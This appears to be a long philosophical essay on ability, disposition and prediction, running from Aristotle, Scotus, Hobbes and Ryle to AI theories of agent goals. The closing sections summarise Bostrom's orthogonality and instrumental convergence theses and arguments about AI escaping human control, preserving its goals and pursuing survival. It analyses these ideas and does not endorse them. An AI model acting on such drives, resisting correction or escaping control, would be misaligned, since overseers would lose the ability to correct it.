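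This claim is about what the state leads to, and it doesn't limit what the person can do. A healthy man can fake a limp, but his health is not what makes him do it. Later in *Book 5*, Aristotle discusses the popular idea that a just person is even more capable of unjust deeds than an unjust one. The just person could wound a neighbour, for example, just as a brave man could throw away his shield and run. Aristotle does not deny this. He says that acting unjustly or like a coward consists only "incidentally" in doing such things. A just treasurer therefore keeps the capability to steal. Grgić writes that a just person is not capable of acting both justly and unjustly. This is too strong if it means that she lacks the capability to act unjustly, but her justice never leads her to steal.

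In book 2, Aristotle argues that virtues are not faculties. He divides what is in the soul into passions such as anger, faculties that make people capable of feeling those passions, and states of character that make them feel the passions well or badly. Nobody is praised or blamed merely for being capable of anger. People have these faculties by nature, but they do not become good or bad by nature. Virtues are not passions either, so they must be states of character.

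As Grgić points out, "faculty" has a very narrow meaning in this passage. An argument about the capacity to feel anger does not show that justice is unlike medicine. The point about nature doesn't distinguish them either, since Aristotle thinks people acquire both crafts and virtues through practice.

A better argument comes one chapter earlier. Aristotle says that the product of a craft can be good whatever state its maker is in. To act justly in the full sense, however, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". A craft requires only the knowledge, and knowledge counts for little or nothing in having a virtue. If this is right, justice cannot be the special knowledge that Socrates' way out requires. Aristotle compares people who hope to become good through theory to patients who listen carefully to their doctors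 but follow none of their instructions.

### Why virtue needs no separate desire

Grgić doubts that even the passage in book 5 settles whether virtues work differently from rational powers. A just person has the right conception of what is good, so she can also explain why unjust acts are bad, and in that sense her virtue covers both just and unjust acts. Grgić also denies that anyone does harm *as a doctor*, so the contrast between a two-sided skill and a one-sided virtue is less sharp than it appears.

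For Grgić, the decisive difference between a skill and a virtue is how a person puts it to use. A skill needs a separate desire to set it to work, but a virtue does not. When a friendly person raises her arm to greet someone, her friendliness governs her goal, her choice of a greeting as the means, and her desire to act. She is not adding a wish to be friendly to a neutral social skill. Grgić concludes that virtues are "self-actualizing", because they already govern the desires needed to exercise them.

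Being friendly requires wanting to treat others well, even if the knowledge involved can be separated from the virtue. It may be separable, since a swindler can greet people just as warmly and seems to have the same social skill as a friendly person. But a person who no longer wants to treat others well has stopped being friendly, however charming she remains, whereas a doctor who no longer wants to heal anyone still knows medicine.

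### What knowing someone's character adds

A skill can be used for opposite ends, and a person's character largely determines which one they pursue. An observer who knows only that a treasurer is an expert with accounts can't tell whether she will protect the money or steal it. If the observer also knows that she is just, theft becomes very unlikely. Skill still matters, because a just treasurer who can't add may lose the money by mistake.

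Knowing a person's character is rarely enough to predict exactly what they will do, though. In the *Republic*, Socrates and Polemarchus agree that one should not return a deposit to an owner who asks for it while out of his mind, so "just people return what they owe" is only a rough guide. Aristotle says in book 2 that no art or precept covers particular cases, and that people must consider what suits the occasion. To predict what a just person will do, an observer has to work out what justice requires in the circumstances, which may be harder than recognising that she is just.

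Knowing only that someone lacks a virtue helps less. Aristotle says there are many ways to go wrong and only one way to go right. A soldier without courage might be a coward who runs away or a rash man who charges at every danger, and an observer needs to know which.

### How people acquire a character and how reliably it shows

One could object that Aristotle has only moved the question back a step, because something must still explain why the treasurer has the character that keeps her from stealing. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. But playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, and dealing with other people makes some just and others unjust. A stone, by contrast, can't be trained to rise even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times. A person without a settled character could become just or unjust, so something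 must determine which.

Aristotle's answer at least stops the question from going back forever. He notes that someone who doesn't know grammar can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or because another person suggests it. Children can presumably do just acts in the same way before they are just. At that stage, the people who raise them, teach them and make their laws do much of the deciding. Aristotle thinks habits formed in youth make "all the difference". An observer can also learn about someone's upbringing long before the act in question, so moving the question back to upbringing may make prediction easier.

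It is harder to be sure what character a person has. If we judge the treasurer to be just only because she has never stolen, then in predicting that she won't steal we are only assuming that her record will continue. And if she does steal, a defender of Aristotle can always say that her character was never firm enough to count as justice. Defended in this way, the claim that just people act justly is empty, because no theft could count against it.

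Aristotle does treat what a person enjoys as a further sign of character. Suppose two people turn down wine at every dinner, one gladly and the other resentfully. Aristotle would call the first temperate and the second self-indulgent, although their records are identical. The second would probably start drinking if whatever was holding him back went away. This makes character more than a summary of past behaviour, though people can hide what they enjoy.

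Aristotle also says that the acts that produce a virtue strengthen it, and that acting differently destroys it. This is hard to reconcile with his description of virtuous character as unchangeable. He may mean that a fully formed character is very hard to change, but Grgić notes that many actions come from characters that have not fully developed. Someone who knows the character of such a person can predict only what that person is likely to do, and a judgement that was accurate a few years ago may be out of date.

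## From the medieval will to modern analyses of "can"

Aristotle held that desire or choice determines how a doctor uses her medical knowledge. Many later philosophers thought this answer was incomplete, because people have conflicting desires and can apparently refuse to act on any of them. Medieval thinkers attributed the decision to a separate power, the will. Thomas Hobbes argued that once a power is complete, nothing is left to decide. Twentieth-century philosophers asked what makes it true that a person "can" do something.

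### Alexander and the power not to act

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle in the early third century CE, argued in *On Fate* against the view that fate brings about everything people do. As Grgić explains, Alexander combined the power for opposites in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* with the claim in Aristotle's ethics that our actions are up to us. Alexander divides what happens in accordance with reason into what people make by a craft and what they do by choice. He says that in both cases the agent also has the power not to make or do the thing. A carpenter who makes a bed was equally able not to make it, and Alexander thinks it absurd to say that the bed came about by fate.

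This is a significant change. Aristotle's doctor can make a patient well or ill, and her knowledge of health explains how she could do either. Alexander's carpenter can make a bed or not make one, but carpentry explains only the making, since not making a bed takes no skill. Alexander therefore needs something more general than a craft, and he finds it in human reason. He says that being rational means having in oneself the principle of both choosing a thing and not choosing it. Grgić objects that Aristotle's rational powers can't support a theory this broad, because they explain the arts and teaching, not reasoned action in general.

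Alexander's opponents argued that if the same person could act differently in exactly the same circumstances, something would happen without a cause. Alexander replied that the person is the cause. But the carpenter is there whether he makes the bed or goes home, so an observer who knows that he is the cause still can't tell which he will do.

### Whether the will must follow the intellect

*Introduction* summarises the historian Michael Frede's view that the idea of the will as a power to make choices emerged in Stoic thought in late antiquity. A choice in this sense is a mental act that precedes and causes a voluntary action, such as walking. Augustine took up the idea and claimed that only the mind's own will and free choice explain why it does good or evil. Medieval philosophers then commonly described the will as a power "for either of two outcomes".

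Medieval intellectualists and voluntarists agreed that the will needs guidance from the practical intellect, which deliberates and judges which option is best. They disagreed about whether the will has to follow that judgement. Suppose the apostle Peter deliberates about whether to deny Christ and concludes, out of fear, that doing so is best all things considered. Intellectualists said Peter must then choose to deny him, while voluntarists said he could still refuse to.

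In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in the *Summa theologiae* that choice requires a judgement from the intellect and the will's acceptance of it. Many scholars read him as an intellectualist, but he also says in the same work that the will moves the intellect, and that only something good in every respect would compel the will. A woman considering a job abroad, for example, can dwell on the salary or on the distance from her parents, and what she dwells on affects what she concludes. On this view, an observer could predict her choice from her final judgement, but perhaps not from the facts in front of her alone.

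John Duns Scotus, a leading voluntarist who wrote a generation later, discusses Aristotle's division of powers in his *Questions on the Metaphysics*, book IX, question 15. He thinks the deepest division is between powers that are determined to act in one way, which he calls natures, and a power that determines itself. Fire is a nature, and Scotus argues that the intellect is one too. Someone who understands the premises of a proof and sees that the conclusion follows can't decide to disbelieve it. The intellect's object determines what it does, much as wax in front of a fire determines what the fire heats.

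Scotus holds that a doctor's knowledge of medicine covers both health and disease but cannot select between them, because it belongs to the intellect. Aristotle had already argued that such a power would produce both results at once if it acted automatically. Scotus concludes that only the will is a rational power in the strict sense, because only the will can choose one act or its opposite, or make no choice. The intellect is rational in a weaker sense, because the will needs the knowledge the intellect provides to have anything to choose between.

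Scotus distinguishes two ways of being undetermined. A lump of clay lacks a shape and has to get one from a potter, whereas the will already has more than enough to produce either act. This is his answer to the objection that an undetermined power needs something else to determine it. He says there is no further cause to give for why the will chose this act, just as there is none for why heat heats. His evidence is that people who choose something experience that they could have chosen otherwise.

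That evidence is weak, because a person unaware of what caused her choice would probably have the same experience. Scotus has a better argument against the intellectualists. If Peter's judgement settles his choice, and his intellect could not have judged differently, then Peter had no more control over the outcome than fire has over whether it melts wax.

Under voluntarism, an observer can still use a person's judgement to predict what she will do. Scotus says only that she *can* go against her judgement, and people may rarely do so. Later voluntarists also limited what the will could do without a reason. In the late sixteenth century, Francisco Suárez allowed the will to reject a course of action that the intellect recommends. *Introduction* describes Dominik Perler's reading, on which the will does so because the course isn't good in every respect. A traveller who judges the train better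 than the bus can reject the train because it costs more. Suárez says she can also take the bus, but Perler objects that Suárez doesn't explain this well. The fare is a reason against the train, but she has already taken it into account and still thinks the train is better.

Christian August Crusius, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that reasons are necessary for a choice but not sufficient. According to Sonja Schierbaum, whose account is summarised in *Introduction*, he thought the agent must also add an "active embrace" of one option. This is plausible for a shopper facing two identical tins, who has a reason to take a tin but none to take the left one. An observer who knows her reasons can predict that she will leave with a tin, and can rule out nearly everything else in the shop, but can't predict which tin she will take.

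### Hobbes on complete power

In chapter 10 of *De Corpore* (1655), Hobbes argues that an agent with complete power to do something must do it. His argument depends on his definitions:

1. The complete cause of an event consists of everything the event requires, both in the thing that acts and in the thing it acts on.
2. Once all of this is present, the event happens at that instant. If anything is missing, it does not happen.
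3. "Power" is another name for the same requirements. People speak of a cause when they look back at an effect, and of a power when they look forward to one.
4. So a complete power is a complete cause, and the act follows as soon as the power is complete.

Hobbes concludes that every possible act happens at some time. If an act never happens, then its requirements never all came together, so nothing ever had complete power to produce it and it was never possible. On this view, a wine glass that someone packs carefully, uses for years and then melts down without a crack could never have broken.

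This sounds like the Megarian view that a builder cannot build while he is at lunch. Hobbes differs from the Megarians in allowing that an act can be possible now because it will happen later. But he also says that an agent and the thing it acts on have power only if they come together, so neither the builder's skill nor his bricks are enough on their own.

For Hobbes, complete power to perform a human action includes a desire. In *Leviathan*, he defines the will as the last appetite in deliberation, immediately before the act. A doctor with the patient and the poison in front of her therefore lacks complete power to kill him until she has formed that appetite. Aristotle had treated this desire as deciding how she uses her power, but Hobbes treats it as part of the power.

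So Hobbes has not shown that the doctor must do what she has the power to do, if "power" means what she keeps when she puts the bottle down and goes home. She must do it if "power" means the skill, the occasion and the last appetite together, but that follows from his definition of a complete cause. Beyond the definitions, Hobbes and Scotus disagree about whether earlier causes made her act. Hobbes thinks that earlier causes produced her last appetite, and that still earlier causes produced those. Scotus could accept Hobbes's sense of "power" and reply that the doctor's power is incomplete until her will acts, and that nothing earlier made it act.

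Like any capability defined to include the wish to use it, Hobbes's complete power is of little use for forecasting. The ordinary sense of "can" is more practical. The owner of the wine glass packs it carefully because she knows it can break, and her packing may be why it never does. On Hobbes's definition, if the glass never breaks, it was never in danger of breaking.

### Ryle on what someone can do and tends to do

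Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacks the idea that a voluntary action needs a separate mental act of will to cause it. Ryle points out that nobody can say how many acts of will it takes to recite a nursery rhyme backwards. He also asks whether the act of will is itself voluntary. If so, it needs an earlier act of will, and the series never ends. If not, it is hard to see how it could make the recital voluntary. Scotus would reply that the will determines itself and needs no earlier act, but the argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an action is voluntary only because an act of will caused it.

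Ryle prefers to explain behaviour by dispositions, and he distinguishes capacities from tendencies. Roughly, to say that a dog *can* howl is to say that one can't rely on it to stay silent. To say that it *tends* to howl when the moon shines is to say that it probably will howl then. A thing can do whatever it tends to do, but it need not tend to do everything it can. Someone choosing a flat will care much more about whether the man upstairs tends to play the trumpet at midnight than about whether he can play it.

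Ryle also applies the distinction to words for states of mind. "Know" is a capacity word, since a person who knows how to spell a word can spell it correctly. "Believe" is a tendency word. A skater who believes the ice is thin will tend to keep near the edge, warn her friends and imagine falling in. Her belief is therefore a better guide to where she will skate than her skill.

A tendency helps us predict behaviour, much as a virtue does for Aristotle, although a tendency can be good, bad or neither. Ryle thinks it also explains what happens, as when we say a window broke because it was brittle. But it doesn't explain why this window is brittle and another is not. Predictions based on a tendency are also only probable, so a tenant who knows about the trumpet still can't be sure of hearing it tonight.

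### What a person would do if she tried

Ryle's rough account of "can" is too weak for skills, since one can't rule out that a beginner will hit the bull's-eye by luck. A popular alternative is the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

G. E. Moore had proposed a similar analysis in *Ethics* (1912), using "chose" instead of "tried". Unlike Hobbes's account, this kind of analysis separates being able to do something from wanting to do it. An honest accountant can embezzle because she would succeed if she tried, even though she never will. The analysis also fits the view that earlier causes determine everything people do, because even if her upbringing ensured that she wouldn't try, it can still be true that she would have succeeded if she had.

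J. L. Austin raised a famous problem in a footnote to *Ifs and Cans* (1956). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions as they were, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green. If the golfer is right, a person can do something and still fail when she tries.

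Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection in *Cans without Ifs* (1968). He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red ones. He has a pathological aversion to these, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot bring himself to choose one. If he did choose one, he would pick it up easily, so the analysis implies that he can take one. But because of his aversion, he can't even touch one.

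Both problems are easier to see in terms of probability. Let T be the person's trying and A her doing the act. Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(A | T) + P(not T) × P(A | not T)

where P(A | T) is the chance that she does it if she tries. The last part covers flukes and accidents, and it is close to zero for most skilled acts.

A golfer who always tries and holes 95% of her short putts has a 0.95 chance of holing the next one, and missing it would not show that she lacked the ability. One could therefore revise the analysis to require success in a large enough share of attempts, which is how the opening section defined capability. This revision handles Austin's golfer but leaves vague how large the share must be.

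It doesn't help with Lehrer's case, where P(A | T) may be 0.99 but the aversion makes P(T), and therefore P(A), zero. One could also require that the person be *able* to try, but then the definition of "can" contains "able", which needs its own analysis. For prediction, it may be better to leave the analysis as an account of skill and estimate separately how likely the person is to try.

Someone watching Lehrer would see only that he never takes a red sweet. A severe phobia might make him unable to, or he might just prefer the green ones. Offering him money would help to tell these apart, since enough money usually overcomes a preference but may not overcome a severe phobia. The distinction matters for predicting what he will do when his reasons change.

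### Having a skill and being able to use it now

The word "can" is also ambiguous between general and specific ability, and this affects Austin's example. A concert pianist on a train can play Chopin in the general sense, since she hasn't forgotten how, but she can't in the specific sense because there is no piano.

Tony Honoré drew a similar distinction in *Can and Can't* (1964). On his account, success or failure decides whether a person could do a particular thing on a particular occasion. If the golfer tried and failed, he could not have holed that putt, although he can hole short putts in general. Austin would say that this gets the golfer's complaint wrong, since the golfer is annoyed about *this* putt.

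Honoré's use of "can" is natural after the event, as when someone says "I tried to lift it and couldn't". It doesn't help with prediction, because an observer would have to wait for the ball to drop to find out whether the golfer was able to hole it. A more useful definition for prediction is that a person has a specific ability when she has the general ability and the opportunity to use it. Under this definition, the golfer had the specific ability even though he missed.

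General ability indicates what someone might do over a long period, and specific ability what she might do in the next few minutes. A locksmith who has left her tools in the van can't open the safe now, but she can fetch them. People who want something badly enough often create the opportunity to do it, so the lack of a specific ability is a guarantee only in the short term. That guarantee is still useful, because a pharmacist can keep people from taking drugs by locking the cabinet, even if they know what the drugs do and want them.

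### Abilities and tendencies that fail to show

Even when the skill and the occasion are both there, something else can block a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. Philosophers then call the disposition *masked*. In Mark Johnston's example, packing inside a fragile glass keeps it from breaking when someone knocks it, but the glass is just as fragile as before.

A disposition can also disappear just when it would show. A live wire normally passes current into any conductor that touches it. C. B. Martin, in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), imagined a device that detects when something is about to touch the wire and cuts the current before contact. Philosophers call dispositions like this *finkish*. A household safety switch works on roughly the same principle, although it has to detect a small leak of current before it cuts the supply.

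These examples are a problem for any analysis of the form "it would do this if that happened". The glass is fragile although it would not break if someone knocked it, and the wire is live although it would not give a shock if someone touched it. David Lewis proposed asking what would happen if the object kept the relevant internal property for long enough. This works for the wire, which would give a shock if it stayed live, but not for the glass, because the glass keeps its structure throughout and the packing still protects it. Saying that fragile things break "unless something interferes" is informative only if one can say in advance what counts as interference.

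Human abilities can be masked too. Suppose a pianist plays a sonata perfectly when she is alone but freezes when anyone listens. A teacher who asks her to play it may wrongly conclude that she never learned the piece. A secret recording would show that she has the skill, but it would mislead a promoter who wanted to know how she would do in a concert.

Tendencies can be hidden in the same way. A driver who speeds everywhere else may slow down for every speed camera he knows about. His record on camera is perfect because of the cameras, so it shows little about how he drives on other roads. A more precise description is that he tends to speed when he thinks nobody is measuring. An observer who knew this could predict both his record and his driving elsewhere, but to learn it she would have to watch him without his knowledge.

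### Powers to act or not to act

Some philosophers today have returned to the idea that a single power can be exercised in two ways. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward describe agency as a power to act or not to act, so that if it is in my power to raise my arm, it is also in my power not to raise it. This is closer to Alexander's view than to Aristotle's, in which the two options are contrary results such as health and disease.

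*Determinism* is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *Introduction* reports that Alvarez explores ways of making two-way powers compatible with it, while Steward argues that they are not. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, contrasts agents with water, which has to dissolve copper sulphate once the conditions are right. A woman in a chair has the power to stand up now and the power to stay seated now. If each power had to operate as soon as its conditions held, she would do both at once. Steward concludes that a person may either use such powers or not, even with everything up to that moment held fixed. She thinks many other animals have them too.

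This resembles Aristotle's argument in chapter 5 of Theta, but he concluded that desire must determine which act occurs. A determinist can agree with him by counting desire among the conditions. If the woman wants to stand, the conditions for standing are complete and those for staying seated are not, so no contradiction arises.

The dispute is therefore about whether desire is one more condition for using a skill. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, tests this with a doctor who has periodic attacks of anxiety so severe that he cannot work, although he keeps all his medical knowledge. If freedom from anxiety is a condition for using his skill, then some conditions are psychological, and it is hard to see why desire should not be one too. If it is not a condition, we need an explanation of how anxiety differs from temporary paralysis, which would stop him from working just as effectively.

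Steward answers that desire, in the sense in which it explains every voluntary act, usually doesn't exist before the act. We see that someone has done something, find no sign that she did it under duress or by mistake, and conclude that she wanted to do it. If this is right, desire could not have determined the act or helped anyone predict it. But many desires clearly come first. A man who buys poison on Monday, changes his victim's dinner plans on Tuesday and serves the meal on Wednesday already wanted something on Monday, and a detective who discovered it then could have warned the victim. Steward may be right about a person who idly scratches her ear, but the account doesn't seem to fit people who plan.

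She also uses two-way powers to explain a kind of example named after Harry Frankfurt. Jones kills Smith of his own free will. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black was ready to interfere with his brain and make him kill Smith if he did not do it himself. It seems that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, but Steward replies that he could have refrained from the *act* of killing him, because under Black's control Jones would have been an instrument, like the axe in his hand. An observer who knew about Black could be certain that Smith would die without knowing what Jones would decide.

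### Whether a two-way power explains what it does

Kim Frost has raised two objections to powers of this kind. The earlier one, which Steward discusses at length, is a dilemma that assumes what a power is depends on what it is a power to do. If a single description covers both ways of using a supposed two-way power, it is really a one-way power, just as someone who cries on different days of the week does not have a seven-way power to cry. If no single description covers both, there seem to be two ordinary powers, one to act and one to refrain.

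Steward answers that not using a power isn't a way of using it. A woman who has not sung for an hour has had the power to sing throughout, but she has not been exercising it by not singing. The only way to exercise the power to sing is to sing. The power is two-way because, when she has the opportunity to sing, she might or might not do so. Some refusals are actions, such as snubbing an acquaintance by not greeting him, but most of the things a person is not doing require nothing from her.

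In a more recent paper in the journal *Philosophy*, Frost argues that a power should explain its exercises as *no accident* relative to that power. Fire's power to heat meets this requirement, because it is no accident that a fire heats wax. On Frost's reading of Aristotle, medicine also meets it, whether the doctor cures or kills. Frost claims that only Aristotle's view explains both contrary exercises in this way and that later views tend to break the principle. Scotus's account of the will is an obvious target. If Peter's will was equally able to deny Christ or refuse to, and nothing else settled which he did, then pointing to his will does not seem to explain why he denied Christ.

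Steward's reply to the dilemma predates this paper, but it also gives her the best answer to the new objection. The principle is about exercises of a power, and on her account the only way to exercise the power to sing is to sing. When a trained singer sings, her power explains the song just as well as medicine explains a cure. When she stays silent, she is not exercising the power, so there is no exercise for it to explain.

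Frost could still ask why she sang rather than staying silent. Her power to sing does not explain that, but medical knowledge has the same limitation. It explains how a poisoner managed to kill his victim but not why he killed him rather than curing him, which is why Aristotle brought in desire. Steward's powers satisfy the no-accident principle if it requires only that the act not be a fluke. If it required a power to explain which of two options occurs, they would fail, but so would Aristotle's rational powers.

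The reply works less well for Scotus, since choosing to deny Christ and choosing not to are both exercises of the will. He would have to say that neither choice is an accident, because Peter had a reason for each, fear in one case and loyalty in the other. That seems adequate when there are reasons on both sides, but it is much less convincing if the will can choose something that the person sees no reason to choose.

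Steward faces a similar difficulty in separating free action from chance. She once thought that radium had a two-way power, because an atom may or may not emit a particle at a given moment, but she now calls this a mistake. Salt starts to dissolve when someone drops it into water, whereas nobody can make a radium atom emit a particle at a chosen moment, and nothing about the atom explains why it emitted one when it did. But on her own view, nothing before an action makes a person act at that moment either. She grants that radium settles something when it emits a particle, and denies only that it does so by exercising a two-way power. The comparison with salt in water does little to show why a person's action should count as the exercise of such a power.

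Her example does show that undetermined events can still be predictable in the aggregate. In a sample of radium's most common isotope, about half the atoms decay within 1,600 years, but nobody can say which ones will. Free choices could also follow stable patterns even if nothing determines any single choice. A customer who orders coffee on nineteen mornings out of twenty may be free each morning to order tea, and the café can still expect a coffee order.

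## Predicting an agent from its options and its goals

Knowing what someone wants helps to predict what they will do in new situations. A café owner who knows that a customer nearly always orders coffee can predict tomorrow's order without knowing why she orders it. If the coffee machine breaks, her past orders are less helpful, and her reason for ordering coffee matters more. If she comes for the caffeine, she will probably take a black tea, and if she comes for the taste, she may walk to the café next door. Several theories in AI research treat a goal as the deciding factor in what an agent does, much as Aristotle treated desire.

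### Newell's principle of rationality

Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, such as circuits or a program. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program, where an observer describes a system as an *agent* with goals, knowledge and a set of actions its body can perform. The observer then predicts its behaviour from one law, the *principle of rationality*: an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals.

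The observer can predict the agent without knowing how it works inside, because the agent's knowledge is about the world around it, which the observer can see too. The observer can imagine having the agent's goals, look at the same surroundings and work out what to do. The goals are inside the agent, but Newell thinks they are fairly stable. An observer can infer them from behaviour or, with adult humans, sometimes ask.

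"Selecting" an action here only makes it a candidate. If a woman wants to get to the station, and two buses and a taxi go there, all three are candidates. If she also wants to save money, the taxi is no longer a candidate, because Newell adds a rule that an agent prefers actions that serve both of its goals. The observer can now predict that she will take a bus, but not which one.

Sometimes an agent has two goals and no action serves both. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two identical doors. A tiger is behind one, and a woman he will marry if he opens the door is behind the other. The princess knows which is which and signals a door to him. She doesn't want him to die, but she doesn't want to lose him to a rival either, and the story ends without revealing which door she chose. Newell argues that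 we couldn't work out her choice even from a complete account of her knowledge, and he calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete".

A theorist could fill the gap by giving the princess a complete ranking of possible outcomes. Newell objects that this abandons the attempt to connect actions with goals through knowledge, since the ranking just specifies what she would choose. The objection is fair if the theorist infers the ranking from the choice itself. But an observer can also learn a ranking from some choices and use it to predict others, and such a ranking has some content because those predictions can fail.

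The principle of rationality, like any claim about a deciding factor, is useful only to an observer who has separate evidence about the agent. If a woman promises to meet a friend at a restaurant and doesn't arrive, she may have forgotten the address, not wanted to come, or missed her train, and the principle is compatible with all three explanations.

Newell's agents also know everything that follows logically from what they know. He admits that this is only an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but badly for predicting what a person will conclude from a new set of mathematical axioms in a few minutes. It fails for chess because the rules logically determine which moves are best, which would mean that a beginner who has learned the rules plays as well as a world champion.

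Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates systems that gain knowledge as they learn from systems that only become more efficient. A chess program that learns to search faster but learns no new facts belongs to the second group. It wins more games, although its description at the knowledge level stays the same. To predict who will win at chess, an observer needs to know the players' skill as well as what they know and want.

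### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves. If he tried, he would guess the best move he could find himself, and he would guess the same move for the grandmaster. His belief in Kasparov's skill therefore doesn't change his predictions of single moves.

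Yudkowsky's belief in Kasparov's skill does affect his prediction about the end of the game. He expects it to finish in one of the vast number of positions that are wins for Kasparov, though he has no idea which. The more highly he rates Kasparov, the more probability he gives to those positions as a whole. The belief can be tested, because a loss or a draw would be evidence against it.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict a single turn or knowing where in the city they start. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. The prediction works because the friend chooses each turn to get them to the airport. If the police have closed a road, the friend takes another and they still arrive.

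In both examples, the observer uses capability and goal together. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make a missed flight more likely. Someone who knew how well the friend drove but was wrong about what he wanted would therefore make a confident but badly wrong prediction.

The method also doesn't predict how an agent will reach its goal. A passenger may only need to know that the driver will get to the airport, but a pedestrian needs to know whether the car is about to turn left across the crossing. A driver who is desperate to arrive on time may speed or jump a red light, and the prediction that he will get there doesn't rule this out.

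### Equal abilities and opposite goals

A small calculation separates what the options contribute from what the goal contributes. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of four outcomes, A, B, C and D, and that some measure gives them these values:

A = 2, B = 5, C = 1, D = 9

An agent that maximises the measure picks D, while one with the same four options and the opposite goal picks C. The two agents are equally capable, since each could have reached any of the four, but their outcomes are as far apart on the measure as the options allow. An observer who knew only their capabilities could narrow each agent's choice to A, B, C or D but couldn't predict which one it would pick.

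Knowing only the goal isn't enough to predict behaviour either. If D becomes unreachable, the maximiser picks B instead, while the agent with the opposite goal still picks C. Taking away an option changes behaviour only if the agent would have used it. A pharmacist who locks the drug cabinet can't tell whether the lock changed anything unless she knows whether anyone wanted the drugs.

### Whether intelligence restricts the goal

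In this example, the options and the goal can vary separately. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that greater intelligence need not bring better goals. If it always did, options and goals would not vary separately in real agents, and an observer could infer a good deal about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

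The "almost" allows for a few difficult combinations of intelligence and goal. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn any number of facts, including facts about what is good, without acquiring a new goal. Bostrom says his argument would hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as a very intelligent agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommended. He also allows that a fully rational agent might have to care about morality. His argument would still hold, because an agent could be excellent at planning without being fully rational.

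The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not make any particular combination easy to build. It also does not establish how often each combination will occur. A hand of thirteen spades is possible from a well-shuffled pack, but card players don't expect one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI when they defend the modest claim about possibility and then reason as if they had shown that dangerous goals are likely.

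Bostrom separately claims that, in practice, an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is less obvious for language models, since their developers train them on human-written text and human ratings rather than writing a goal into them. He also describes two ways to learn about an agent's goals before it acts. If its designers are competent, an observer can ask what goals they intended it to have. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives.

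### The objection that a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to an argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its premises are Bostrom's thesis and the claim that AI far more intelligent than humans is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises, but think both are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

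Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a much more intelligent agent could not do the same.

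A defender of Bostrom can accept that an intelligent agent could revise its goals after reflecting on them. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some agent at each level of intelligence might keep its goal, and people sometimes revising theirs doesn't show that every intelligent agent must. An agent that reflects also needs some standard to judge its goals by. If all it cares about is paperclips, it will notice that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it will have a reason to keep the goal. Bostrom makes this point too, though he lists exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

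This reply is enough to save the thesis about possibility, but a prediction based on an agent's present goals may still go out of date if the agent revises them.

Müller and Cannon also consider using instrumental intelligence in both premises. They point out that chess and Go programs already play far better than people but threaten nobody, because such a program has no information about anything beyond the board. This is a good reason not to infer broad powers from a narrow skill, but it doesn't show that planning ability must stay narrow, and they grant that a superintelligent agent with only instrumental intelligence is possible.

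### What is useful for almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an observer can predict something about an agent without knowing its goal, even if capability places almost no limit on what that goal could be. According to Bostrom, Omohundro thought advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

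Bostrom develops the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them as means. Survival is one example. An agent that wants to spend the next century counting sand can count more if it survives, even if it places no value on survival itself. Keeping its present goal also helps, for the same reason it helps the paperclip maker.

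Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He also thinks convergence makes more intelligent agents easier to predict in one respect, since they are more likely to notice what would help them.

An agent may have a reason to do something but a better reason to do something else. An agent that will complete its goal by noon has little reason to survive past then, and one that could gather more resources may find that doing so takes too long. The thesis therefore supports a stronger prediction about many agents than about any particular one.

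### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Agents with different goals can act alike. Suppose an agent choosing among the four outcomes first has to go left or right. Going left leads only to B, while going right leaves A, C and D open. With the values given earlier, the maximiser goes right to reach D. The agent with the opposite goal also goes right, to reach C. An observer who didn't know which agent was which could have predicted that both would turn right, but not where either would end up.

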